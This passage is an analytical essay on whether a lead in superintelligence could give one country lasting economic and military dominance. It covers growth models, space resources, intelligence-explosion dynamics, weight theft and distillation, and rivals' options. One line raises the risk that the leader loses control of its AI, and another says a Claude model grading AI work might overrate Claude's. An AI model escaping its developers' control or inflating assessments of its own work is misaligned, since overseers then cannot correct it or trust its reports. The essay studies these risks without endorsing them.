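| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
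|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of a decade is therefore about right if the leader grows by 30 percent a year, which would bring it to 77 percent of world output in ten years. At 10 percent it would have only 39 percent by then, so "tens of percent" has to mean more than ten for the estimate to hold. The third row uses a more moderate forecast from RAND, whose growth model for 2025 to 2045 suggests that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If only one country got that gain, it would need about thirty years to reach half of world output.

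The last row shows how much the leader's share depends on whether other countries also grow quickly. If the rest of the world began growing at 30 percent three years after the leader, the leader's share would stop rising at about 40 percent. If both economies doubled every year instead, the same delay would leave the leader with about 71 percent. A short lead can therefore bring economic dominance, but only if growth is much faster than Aschenbrenner's rate.

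Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could bring the United States' share to about 70 percent. But by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share took from 1500 to 1870 to grow eightfold, and even then it was only about 9 percent.

### Trade and copying

Countries that trade freely grow together to some extent, so Forethought thinks the relevant economic unit is the trading bloc. If every country had AI and the United States, with 25 percent of world output, cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc with more than half of world output would be in a much stronger position, and the United States and its allies together already have that much.

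No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to learn to build chip-making machines like those of the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. It thinks a leader that expected to double its economy every year might accept such a loss, or use the threat of it to get better terms of trade.

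Forethought finds copying a more serious obstacle. An American AI company would have excellent software, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. The company could earn a great deal by helping a German manufacturer build robots, but those robots would be in Germany and could build more there. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose income, and German customers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

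A country that leads in superintelligence could keep its discoveries secret. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told OpenAI's interviewers that a country that "goes quiet" while it develops fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world", according to Pruet and colleagues. The country could keep a fusion plant behind a fence, but it would have to sell the cars to make money from them, and buyers could take them apart to learn how they work.

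Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips. A group that seized power in the leading country might also try to do this. Members of a dominant bloc would also worry about one another, because 51 percent of the world's economy could leave the other 49 percent behind, and then a majority of that 51 percent could do the same to its partners.

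*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by RAND researchers, studies the same question. It notes that Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and the American lead in semiconductors both eroded as others copied the technology, but warns that a rival could match the leader's AI models without matching its economy.

### Scarce inputs, weak links and demand

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is much lower. He calculated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 percent of tasks and cut their cost by about 14 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

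Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI that does a small share of the work, whereas *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers machines that do all of it, so the two estimates hardly contradict each other. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

Even a fully automated economy would need materials and energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 percent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. Building them with today's designs would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times what geologists think miners could find and extract. Ordinary rock contains far more copper, but at a concentration of about 0.006 percent, compared with around half a percent in typical ore. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, so a shortage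 of copper is more likely to raise costs than to stop growth.

Oil is a tighter limit on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries instead, output would double in about 18 months rather than 11, before allowing for construction delays and consumption.

Growth is also limited by an economy's weak links, the jobs that machines can't do or that people don't want them to do. Suppose people spend half their income on goods whose output grows by 30 percent a year and half on services that still depend on human workers and grow by 2 percent. The whole economy then grows by about 16 percent. But people rarely keep spending the same share of their income on things that become very cheap. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and farming now accounts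 for less than 1 percent of GDP, because people with ten times the income don't eat ten times the food. If spending shifts in this way towards services such as childcare, live music and court cases, overall growth drops towards 2 percent, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Weak links are a better objection to forecasts of GDP than to forecasts of national power. A government can build more drones even if unrelated sectors, such as live music, don't become more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore prefer to measure factories, energy and goods. But a weak link inside the drone industry, such as a shortage of explosives or permits, would still limit production.

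Somebody also has to buy what the robots make. If most workers lost their wages, companies would have fewer customers at home unless the government taxed the robots' owners and gave people money to spend. Alternatively, the owners could buy more factories and the state could order weapons. Growth could continue this way for a long time, although ordinary people might benefit little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers two countries of equal size that could both grow at about 120 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. A Forethought interview with the researcher who made that estimate discusses how such competition could make it hard for a country to choose slower growth.

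An authoritarian government might find it easier to hold down consumption, and China would start with other advantages. It accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. The United States could therefore build superintelligence first and still have a slower industrial explosion than China.

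### What AI has done to output so far

Investment in AI is growing rapidly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 total equals more than 2 percent of American GDP, but much of it pays for chips made in Taiwan, so it also increases Taiwan's output.

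Companies have adopted AI more slowly than investors have funded it. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would use it in just under five years. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

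Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to speed up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Releases differ in size, but as a rough calculation, making coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30 percent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work.

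These findings are good evidence that no industrial explosion is happening in 2026, which is not in dispute. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might do the testing and planning as well as the coding, although it could not make customers want ten times as many apps.

Ding makes the best historical case for expecting adoption to matter more than invention. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why one country's economy pulled ahead in each of three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, German companies dominated the new chemical industry, but the American economy grew faster. Ding attributes this to Americans' success in spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. A century later, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry, but American businesses made wider use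 of computers. Both cases count against the view of many historians that countries pull ahead by controlling a few new industries.

In Ding's account, the countries that pulled ahead had many ordinary engineers who could adapt a technology to local needs, not just a few brilliant inventors. His three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and a superintelligence could do the work of millions of engineers. But it could do that work for any country whose companies had access to it. If the leading country sold access, foreign businesses might use the system better than domestic ones. If it kept the system to itself, it would have to put it to use faster than its rivals adopted whatever technology they had to stay ahead.

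### What economic dominance would be worth

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. The Cold War is a counterexample for ordinary growth. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one for much of that time, but the Soviet Union matched or nearly matched most major American weapons. The suggestion is more plausible if technology advances so fast that an economy doubles in a year or two, because the richer country could then spend far more on research while each discovery still mattered.

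Fearon doubts that wealth would settle a dispute between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even massive growth from AGI would not allow a country to take territory from a nuclear-armed adversary. Nuclear weapons already protect North Korea from far richer countries.

American history after the Second World War supports him. In 1948 the diplomat George Kennan estimated that the United States had about half of the world's wealth. That wealth helped it rebuild Western Europe and win allies, but could not make Stalin leave Eastern Europe, even before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

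Unlike Truman's America, a country with 90 percent of world output could offer almost any government more than a rival could, and it could cut off trade with far less harm to itself than to the other country. It could also outspend every rival on submarines and missile defence for decades. A nuclear-armed government could refuse its demands and survive, but might have few allies and a population that wanted to live somewhere richer. Such dominance would amount to hegemony, but it would be a decisive strategic advantage only if it lasted and overcame nuclear deterrence.

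### Launches and satellites

Space matters to this argument because satellites already provide services on Earth, future satellites might provide energy or computing power, and the rest of the solar system contains far more resources than Earth. The United States has a large lead only in existing satellite services.

There were about 320 attempts to launch rockets into orbit in 2025. American companies accounted for roughly 60 percent of these, China for a little under 30 percent and Russia for about 5 percent. SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times. At the end of the year there were around 14,000 working satellites. About three-quarters were American, including more than 9,000 in SpaceX's Starlink internet network, and about a tenth were Chinese.

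This lead is valuable in war, because satellites find targets and carry messages, but its economic value is much smaller. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, put the world's space economy at about $600 billion in 2024, or roughly half a percent of world output. A country that took over all of it would barely change its place in the table of growth rates above.

SpaceX's lead came from landing its rockets, which it first did in 2015, and reusing them, which it first did in 2017. Chinese companies were still trying to land an orbital rocket in 2025. A superintelligence might extend this ten-year lead by designing better rockets, but rivals could watch every launch, and knowing that something works makes it easier to copy.

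### Computing and energy in orbit

A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as the same panel on the ground. AI companies have therefore become interested in orbital data centres. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip. The same month, Google researchers estimated that orbital data centres could compete with those on Earth on energy costs if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought could happen by the mid-2030s. The price is now well over $1,000 per kilogram.

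Weight is a serious problem for orbital data centres. Suppose one needs 10 kilograms of panels, radiators and computers for each kilowatt, which is optimistic. A one-gigawatt data centre, using about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then weigh 10,000 tonnes. Lifting it would take nearly 600 Falcon 9 launches, almost twice the number of launches worldwide in 2025. SpaceX's much larger Starship might do it in about 100 if it can regularly carry 100 tonnes. The data centre would also have to get rid of its heat without air or water, and technicians could not easily replace broken chips.

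Orbit would become more important if countries ran out of places to build power stations, or if local opposition blocked construction. Until then, a leader could usually expand faster on Earth.

### Why a lead beyond Earth might become permanent

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, even at 10 percent efficiency, would increase the world's energy supply more than a billionfold. They suggest that the first country to claim resources in space could dominate all others without taking anything from them. They compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and still has most of that land.

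Forethought explains why taking resources in space could matter even after a technological lead had ended. Growth would eventually slow as countries reached the limits of technology, and those behind would catch up technologically. But they could not catch up in resources if the leader had already taken most of the solar system. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space.

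The value of a short lead in space would depend largely on how fast the space industry could copy itself. Suppose a country lands a robot factory on the Moon or an asteroid, the factory and its copies double in number every year, and a rival lands an identical factory three years later. The leader would have eight times as many factories as the rival for as long as both kept doubling. If both grew until they had claimed every useful site, the leader would hold 89 percent of them. If the factories doubled only every five years, it would hold about 60 percent. A short lead could therefore give a country nearly all the useful sites, but only if the factories copied themselves quickly and each country respected the other's earlier claims.

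Gravity would also help the leader, because a latecomer has to lift its equipment off the Earth while an established industry can build what it needs in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to other stars, where they think defenders would have an advantage because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. If so, the first settlers might keep a star system indefinitely. This would happen long after any rivalry governments are planning for now.

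All of this depends on a space mining and manufacturing industry that doesn't exist. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which ran from 2016 to 2023 and cost more than $1 billion, brought back about 120 grams of material from an asteroid. To capture a thousandth of the Sun's output at Earth's distance, a country would need collectors covering more than two million times the area of the Earth's disc. It could not launch that many by rocket, so it would have to make nearly all of them from material in asteroids or planets.

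Distance would slow early expansion into space. A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so robots would have to solve most problems by themselves. The best opportunities to send spacecraft to Mars come about every 26 months. Missing one could set a rival back about two years, and a leader whose first factory broke down could face the same delay.

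A country could also gain wealth in space that did little for its power on Earth. Metal on an asteroid can't be used to supply a city or defend a border until someone brings it to Earth or makes it into something useful. Information is easier to send than metal, so computing is probably the most likely way for a distant industry to affect politics on Earth.

### Space law and attacks on satellites

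The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty is unclear on whether a company may own what it digs up. A 2015 American law allows American companies to do so, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

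A country could take a great deal in space without claiming territory. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that contain ice. Both the United States and China plan bases in the area. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that more than 50 countries have signed, allow "safety zones" in which others should coordinate their activities to avoid harmful interference. China and Russia have not signed. The first country to build on the best ridge could, in practice, keep others away while denying that it owned the ridge.

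The treaty also has no court or police force, and any member can leave a year after giving notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear rules could still help, because a country that broke them would give others a reason to intervene while they still could. But a leader that expected to control most of the solar system's energy would have an enormous incentive to ignore or reinterpret the rules.

Rivals could attack satellites rather than rely on the law. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia did the same in 2021 and created more than 1,500. Shooting down thousands of Starlink satellites one at a time would be slow and expensive, and SpaceX could replace many of them. A nuclear explosion could damage far more at once. In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific disabled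 around a third of the satellites then in low orbit. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied.

Such an attack would harm every country's satellites, including the attacker's. That restrains China, which has over a thousand, but it would restrain a country with few satellites much less. The more the leader depended on orbit, the more it would have to lose.

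An industry on a distant asteroid would be safer, since a missile would take months to arrive and the defenders could see it coming. But in its early years the industry would depend on rockets and replacement parts from Earth. A nuclear-armed rival that could not reach the asteroid could still hit the launch sites and could threaten the leader's cities to force the leader to share.

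## How long a lead would last

A country that led in superintelligence for twenty years would have time to build most of what its supporters imagine, including the missile shield and the factories in space, but a six-month lead would leave time for very little of this. The durability assumption is that rivals will not catch up before the leader has made its position permanent.

A lead in time is how long ago the leader's AI was as capable as its rival's is now. It differs from a gap in capability, which is how much better the leader's AI is today, and from a gap in usable power, which is how much more the leader can do with the weapons and factories it has. A short lead in time could bring a huge gap in capability but almost none in usable power.

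### From months to multiples

If the capability of the best AI doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, then:

capability gap = 2^(L/d)

If AI capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable as the follower's. If only the leader then speeds up its research tenfold by automating it, its doubling time drops to 0.4 months. Four months later, its AI has doubled in capability ten times, while the follower's has only reached the level the leader's had before the speedup. The leader's AI is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as capable as the follower's.

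What happens after that depends mostly on the follower. In every row below, the follower starts four months behind.

| What happens | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep doubling every four months | 2 | 2 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold and the follower never does | 1,024 | about 270 million |
| The follower also speeds up tenfold, once it reaches the level at which the leader did | 1,024 | 1,024 |
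| The same, but AI can't improve beyond 1,024 times the leader's starting level | 1,024 | 1 |

The second row is hard to believe, because an AI good enough to speed up the leader's research should also speed up the follower's once the follower has one. The third row is more plausible. The follower is always four months behind, but those four months now contain ten doublings instead of one.

The formula also assumes steady exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives an example in which the growth rate rises from 10 percent a month to 20 percent, then 30 percent and so on. In that case, a follower that repeats the leader's path four months later is behind by a factor of about 55 after a year and 6,600 after two.

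A thousandfold gap on some index need not mean a thousandfold gap in power. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that the same progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if an AI goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 100,000, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises a thousandfold, but the success rate rises only from 99 to 99.999 percent. The thousandfold figure can exaggerate or understate the practical difference, depending on the task. Someone who wants one page translated would hardly notice the improvement, but the chance of completing an operation in which 1,000 steps must all go right would rise from almost nothing to 99 percent.

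The gap might also be confined to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. A leader could pull far ahead in narrow capabilities without getting much better at anything its armed forces need.

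### The intelligence explosion argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that hundreds of millions of automated researchers will compress a decade of progress in algorithms, a gain of 100,000-fold or more, into a year or less.

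The main objection is that discoveries get harder to find. Ord shows how economists model the contest between the two effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Then:

rate of improvement = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, and λ and β again allow for duplicated research and harder discoveries. Growth keeps speeding up if λ is larger than β, because each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next discovery harder, and slows down if β is larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β for technology as a whole, and with those values growth would slow down. An explosion driven by software alone therefore requires discoveries in AI to be much easier to find than discoveries in general. They may be, since the field is young and researchers can test many ideas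 in hours, but nobody has measured β well enough to know.

Ord's contribution is to ask how long each pass through the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In a toy model from 1985, computers do the research that doubles computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The speed becomes infinite only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time never fell below a month, for example, there could be only twelve generations in a year, and capability would still be finite at the end of the year, however much each generation improved it.

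In practice, each round of AI self-improvement takes some minimum time. Ord notes that developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up while machines replaced people in the development process, then grow exponentially at a fast rate, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models similar obstacles. In its model, an improvement helps research only after a delay, part of the gain may be lost in development, and further progress gets harder as capability rises.

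This is a good argument against infinite growth but a weak one against a dangerous lead. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would bring a decade of progress every year. He also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The value of a lead also depends on where progress levels off. If it did so before AI could find every submarine, the follower would reach the same plateau a few months later and the leader would gain little. If the plateau were far above that point, the leader would spend those months as the only one with a system that might disarm its rival.

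Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. AI researchers are split. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016.

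### What AI is already doing in AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

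IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Outsiders can't check the ratings, and a Claude model might overrate Claude's work. Still, measurement error alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months.

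Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the 26 percent is a share of tasks and does not measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, before counting Claude's help with the rest. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. One reason may be that people still check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company.

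How long a lead lasts may also depend on which tasks AI can take over. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that clears the lower branches in a day picks a lot of apples that day, but how many it picks the next day depends on whether it can reach higher.

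Cunningham, Althoff and their colleagues try to work out how much AI would have to help with AI research for progress to keep speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms can make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and they also make AI models more capable, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 percent directly and by another 0.3 percent through better models. The total is 0.8 percent, so progress slows in percentage terms. The acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1 percent.

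Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. A ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 percent per point, and about 4 times as productive at 15 percent.

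So AI research had probably not reached the threshold by September 2026, though the return from each point seems to be rising. The estimate depends heavily on what engineers believe about their own productivity. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the economists who made the estimate call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. If the threshold exists, a leader that crossed it first would pull away from its rivals in the months before they crossed it too.

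### How rivals catch up

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to close the gap, though an older copy closes less of it. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every 0.4 months and the stolen copy is one month old, the thief is behind by a factor of about 6 instead of 1,000. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop the best-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take far longer than a few months. Thieves can also take ideas and designs. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

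Situational Awareness treats theft as the biggest threat to the American lead. It warns that China could steal an automated researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, reach superintelligence first. It therefore calls for locking down the laboratories, and its forecast of dominance depends partly on security that doesn't yet exist.

Rivals can also use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. It can collect those answers through an ordinary customer account. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access to that model.

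Some developers release open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, similar to the lag that AISI found in cyber abilities. The gap can also widen. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best closed model was 0.5 percent ahead of the best open one in August 2024 and 3.3 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

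People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years its models were competing with OpenAI's. Restricting people can backfire. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 after accusing him of communist sympathies, and he later led China's missile programme.

Rivals can also repeat a leader's discovery on their own, especially once they know it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

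A government that took over the leading project could close several of these routes. It could stop sales, forbid open releases and keep its scientists from leaving. The lags of recent years come from companies that sell to almost anyone, so they probably understate how long a secret project's lead would last. They also compare only public releases, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased models. But secrecy would cut the project off from outside ideas and customers' money, and it would not stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently.

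### The lead over China

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. With capability doubling every four months, a seven-month lead makes the leading models about 3.4 times as capable.

The gap can look much smaller on other measures. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424, according to Stanford HAI. By the Elo formula, a 54-point difference means people would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. But the people voting mostly judge ordinary conversations, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which model would do better research.

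The gap in computing power is larger and may be harder to close. A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues of about 500 AI supercomputers found that 75 percent of their total computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The study covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers, and the shares may have changed since.

The best reason to expect a leader to keep its lead after a serious theft is that, once AI does the research, a country with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers. Suppose China stole a perfect copy of an American automated researcher but could run only a fifth as many copies. With λ at 0.75, the United States would make progress about 3.3 times as fast. If American AI then doubled in capability every 0.4 months, it would be about 130 times as capable as China's after four months. To keep up, China would need either more chips or a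 regular supply of stolen models.

The advantage in chips is not permanent either. Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that China could compete by outbuilding the United States. It estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If electricity limits the biggest data centres more than chips do, counting supercomputers understates China's position.

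### Earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates how far ahead a leading AI project might be by comparing when different countries first acquired several important technologies, including bombs and satellites. The table covers some of those races and adds two in which the leader stayed far ahead.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
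| Thermonuclear test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months, or about 3 years to a full two-stage design |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |
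| Person on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | No other country so far | more than 57 years |

The short lags come from races in which both sides had large programmes under way before either succeeded. Espionage helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, but the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik without stealing the technology. The Soviet Union gave up on landing people on the Moon after its giant rocket failed four times, and it had little military reason to keep trying. A lead can last for decades even when rivals badly want the technology, as with stealth aircraft, if it depends on materials, manufacturing and experience that they lack. A lead in AI software seems likely to be short, as it was with satellites, but a lead in the most advanced chips could last much longer, as it has with stealth.

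These six cases are too few to supply odds, especially since five are between the same two countries or their close successors in the space and arms races. They are more useful for showing what a lag means in practice. The four months between Sputnik and the first American satellite brought the Soviet Union enormous prestige but no power over the United States, because nobody could do much with satellites in so short a time. Bostrom draws the general lesson that a lag's importance depends on its length relative to the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next begins, so a lag of a few months would be decisive. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it together, and the same lag would be unimportant.

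### Whether a lead of months is enough

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether being ahead is enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that dominance requires a wide gap in AI capability, such as level 30 against level 15. People who want to race seem to assume instead that, at some level, an AI would give its owner complete dominance over even a rival one level below.

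If each level is a doubling, fifteen levels are a factor of about 33,000. By the formula, a leader doubling every four months would have to be five years ahead, which no AI developer has come close to. If its doubling time fell to 0.4 months, a six-month lead would be enough. Their case for doubt is therefore strong if AI progress continues at its recent pace, but much weaker if there is an intelligence explosion. They reply that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

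Some military advantages have sharp thresholds. A sensor that can barely detect a submarine above the background noise is far more useful than one that narrowly misses it, even if the two differ by only a few percent in sensitivity. But to disarm a nuclear power, the leader would need to cross many such thresholds at once, which requires a large lead.

The leader also has to turn its lead into weapons and industry. Suppose the follower gets the same design L months after the leader, and each side then has to build it. The time for which the leader alone has the weapon is:

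window = L + follower's building time − leader's building time

If two countries each need two years to build a new weapon, the one with a four-month lead in AI will have the weapon four months before the other. If the follower can build it in 18 months, the follower will have it two months before the leader. A lead in AI can therefore give a country an advantage even if it is shorter than the time needed to build the weapon, but a country that builds more slowly than its rival can lose a short lead entirely, as the United States might with small drones.

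Factories multiply much more slowly than software improves. If robot factories doubled every year, a four-month lead would give the leader about 26 percent more of them than its rival. The same lead could mean a thousandfold gap in AI capability. The leader's factories might make far better products, but the rival would need only a few months to get AI that could design the same ones. The leader can use its full advantage in AI for weapons that need almost no manufacturing, such as cyberattacks, but it has to act before rivals sabotage its project.

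A government that leads in superintelligence may want to use part of its lead for safety work. Situational Awareness recommends a "healthy lead" partly for this reason, and gives the example of pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. It says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. With a four-month lead, a government that wanted to pause for six months would have to cut its safety work short or let its rival overtake it.

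## How rivals would respond

Every month that a leader spends on safety work, factories or new weapons gives its rivals time to act against it. The non-interference assumption is that rivals can't stop the leader or won't try. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for dominance, because the more decisive a government thinks superintelligence will be, the more it should risk to keep another country from getting it first.

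Suppose a rival considers a limited attack on the leader's data centres. It estimates that the attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if no war follows, a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. If it considers subjugation as bad as nuclear war, attacking is safer when it thinks waiting carries more than about an 18 percent risk of subjugation. If their advisers disagree about AI, two governments with identical weapons could therefore make opposite choices, since one that puts this risk at 5 percent should wait and one that puts it at 50 percent should attack.

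### The choices of a lagging state

A state that is behind has six main choices, and it can combine several of them.

| Choice | When it is attractive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The leader's advantage looks small, slow or tolerable | A mistake may be impossible to reverse |
| Race | The gap looks small enough to close | Less time for safety, and a more frightened leader |
| Steal | The leader's security is poor | The stolen copy soon falls behind |
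| Sabotage | Agents or hackers can reach the project | It may only cause a delay |
| Attack | The rival expects a sudden and permanent loss | War with a nuclear power |
| Bargain | Both sides fear the race and can check on each other | Inspectors may learn military secrets |

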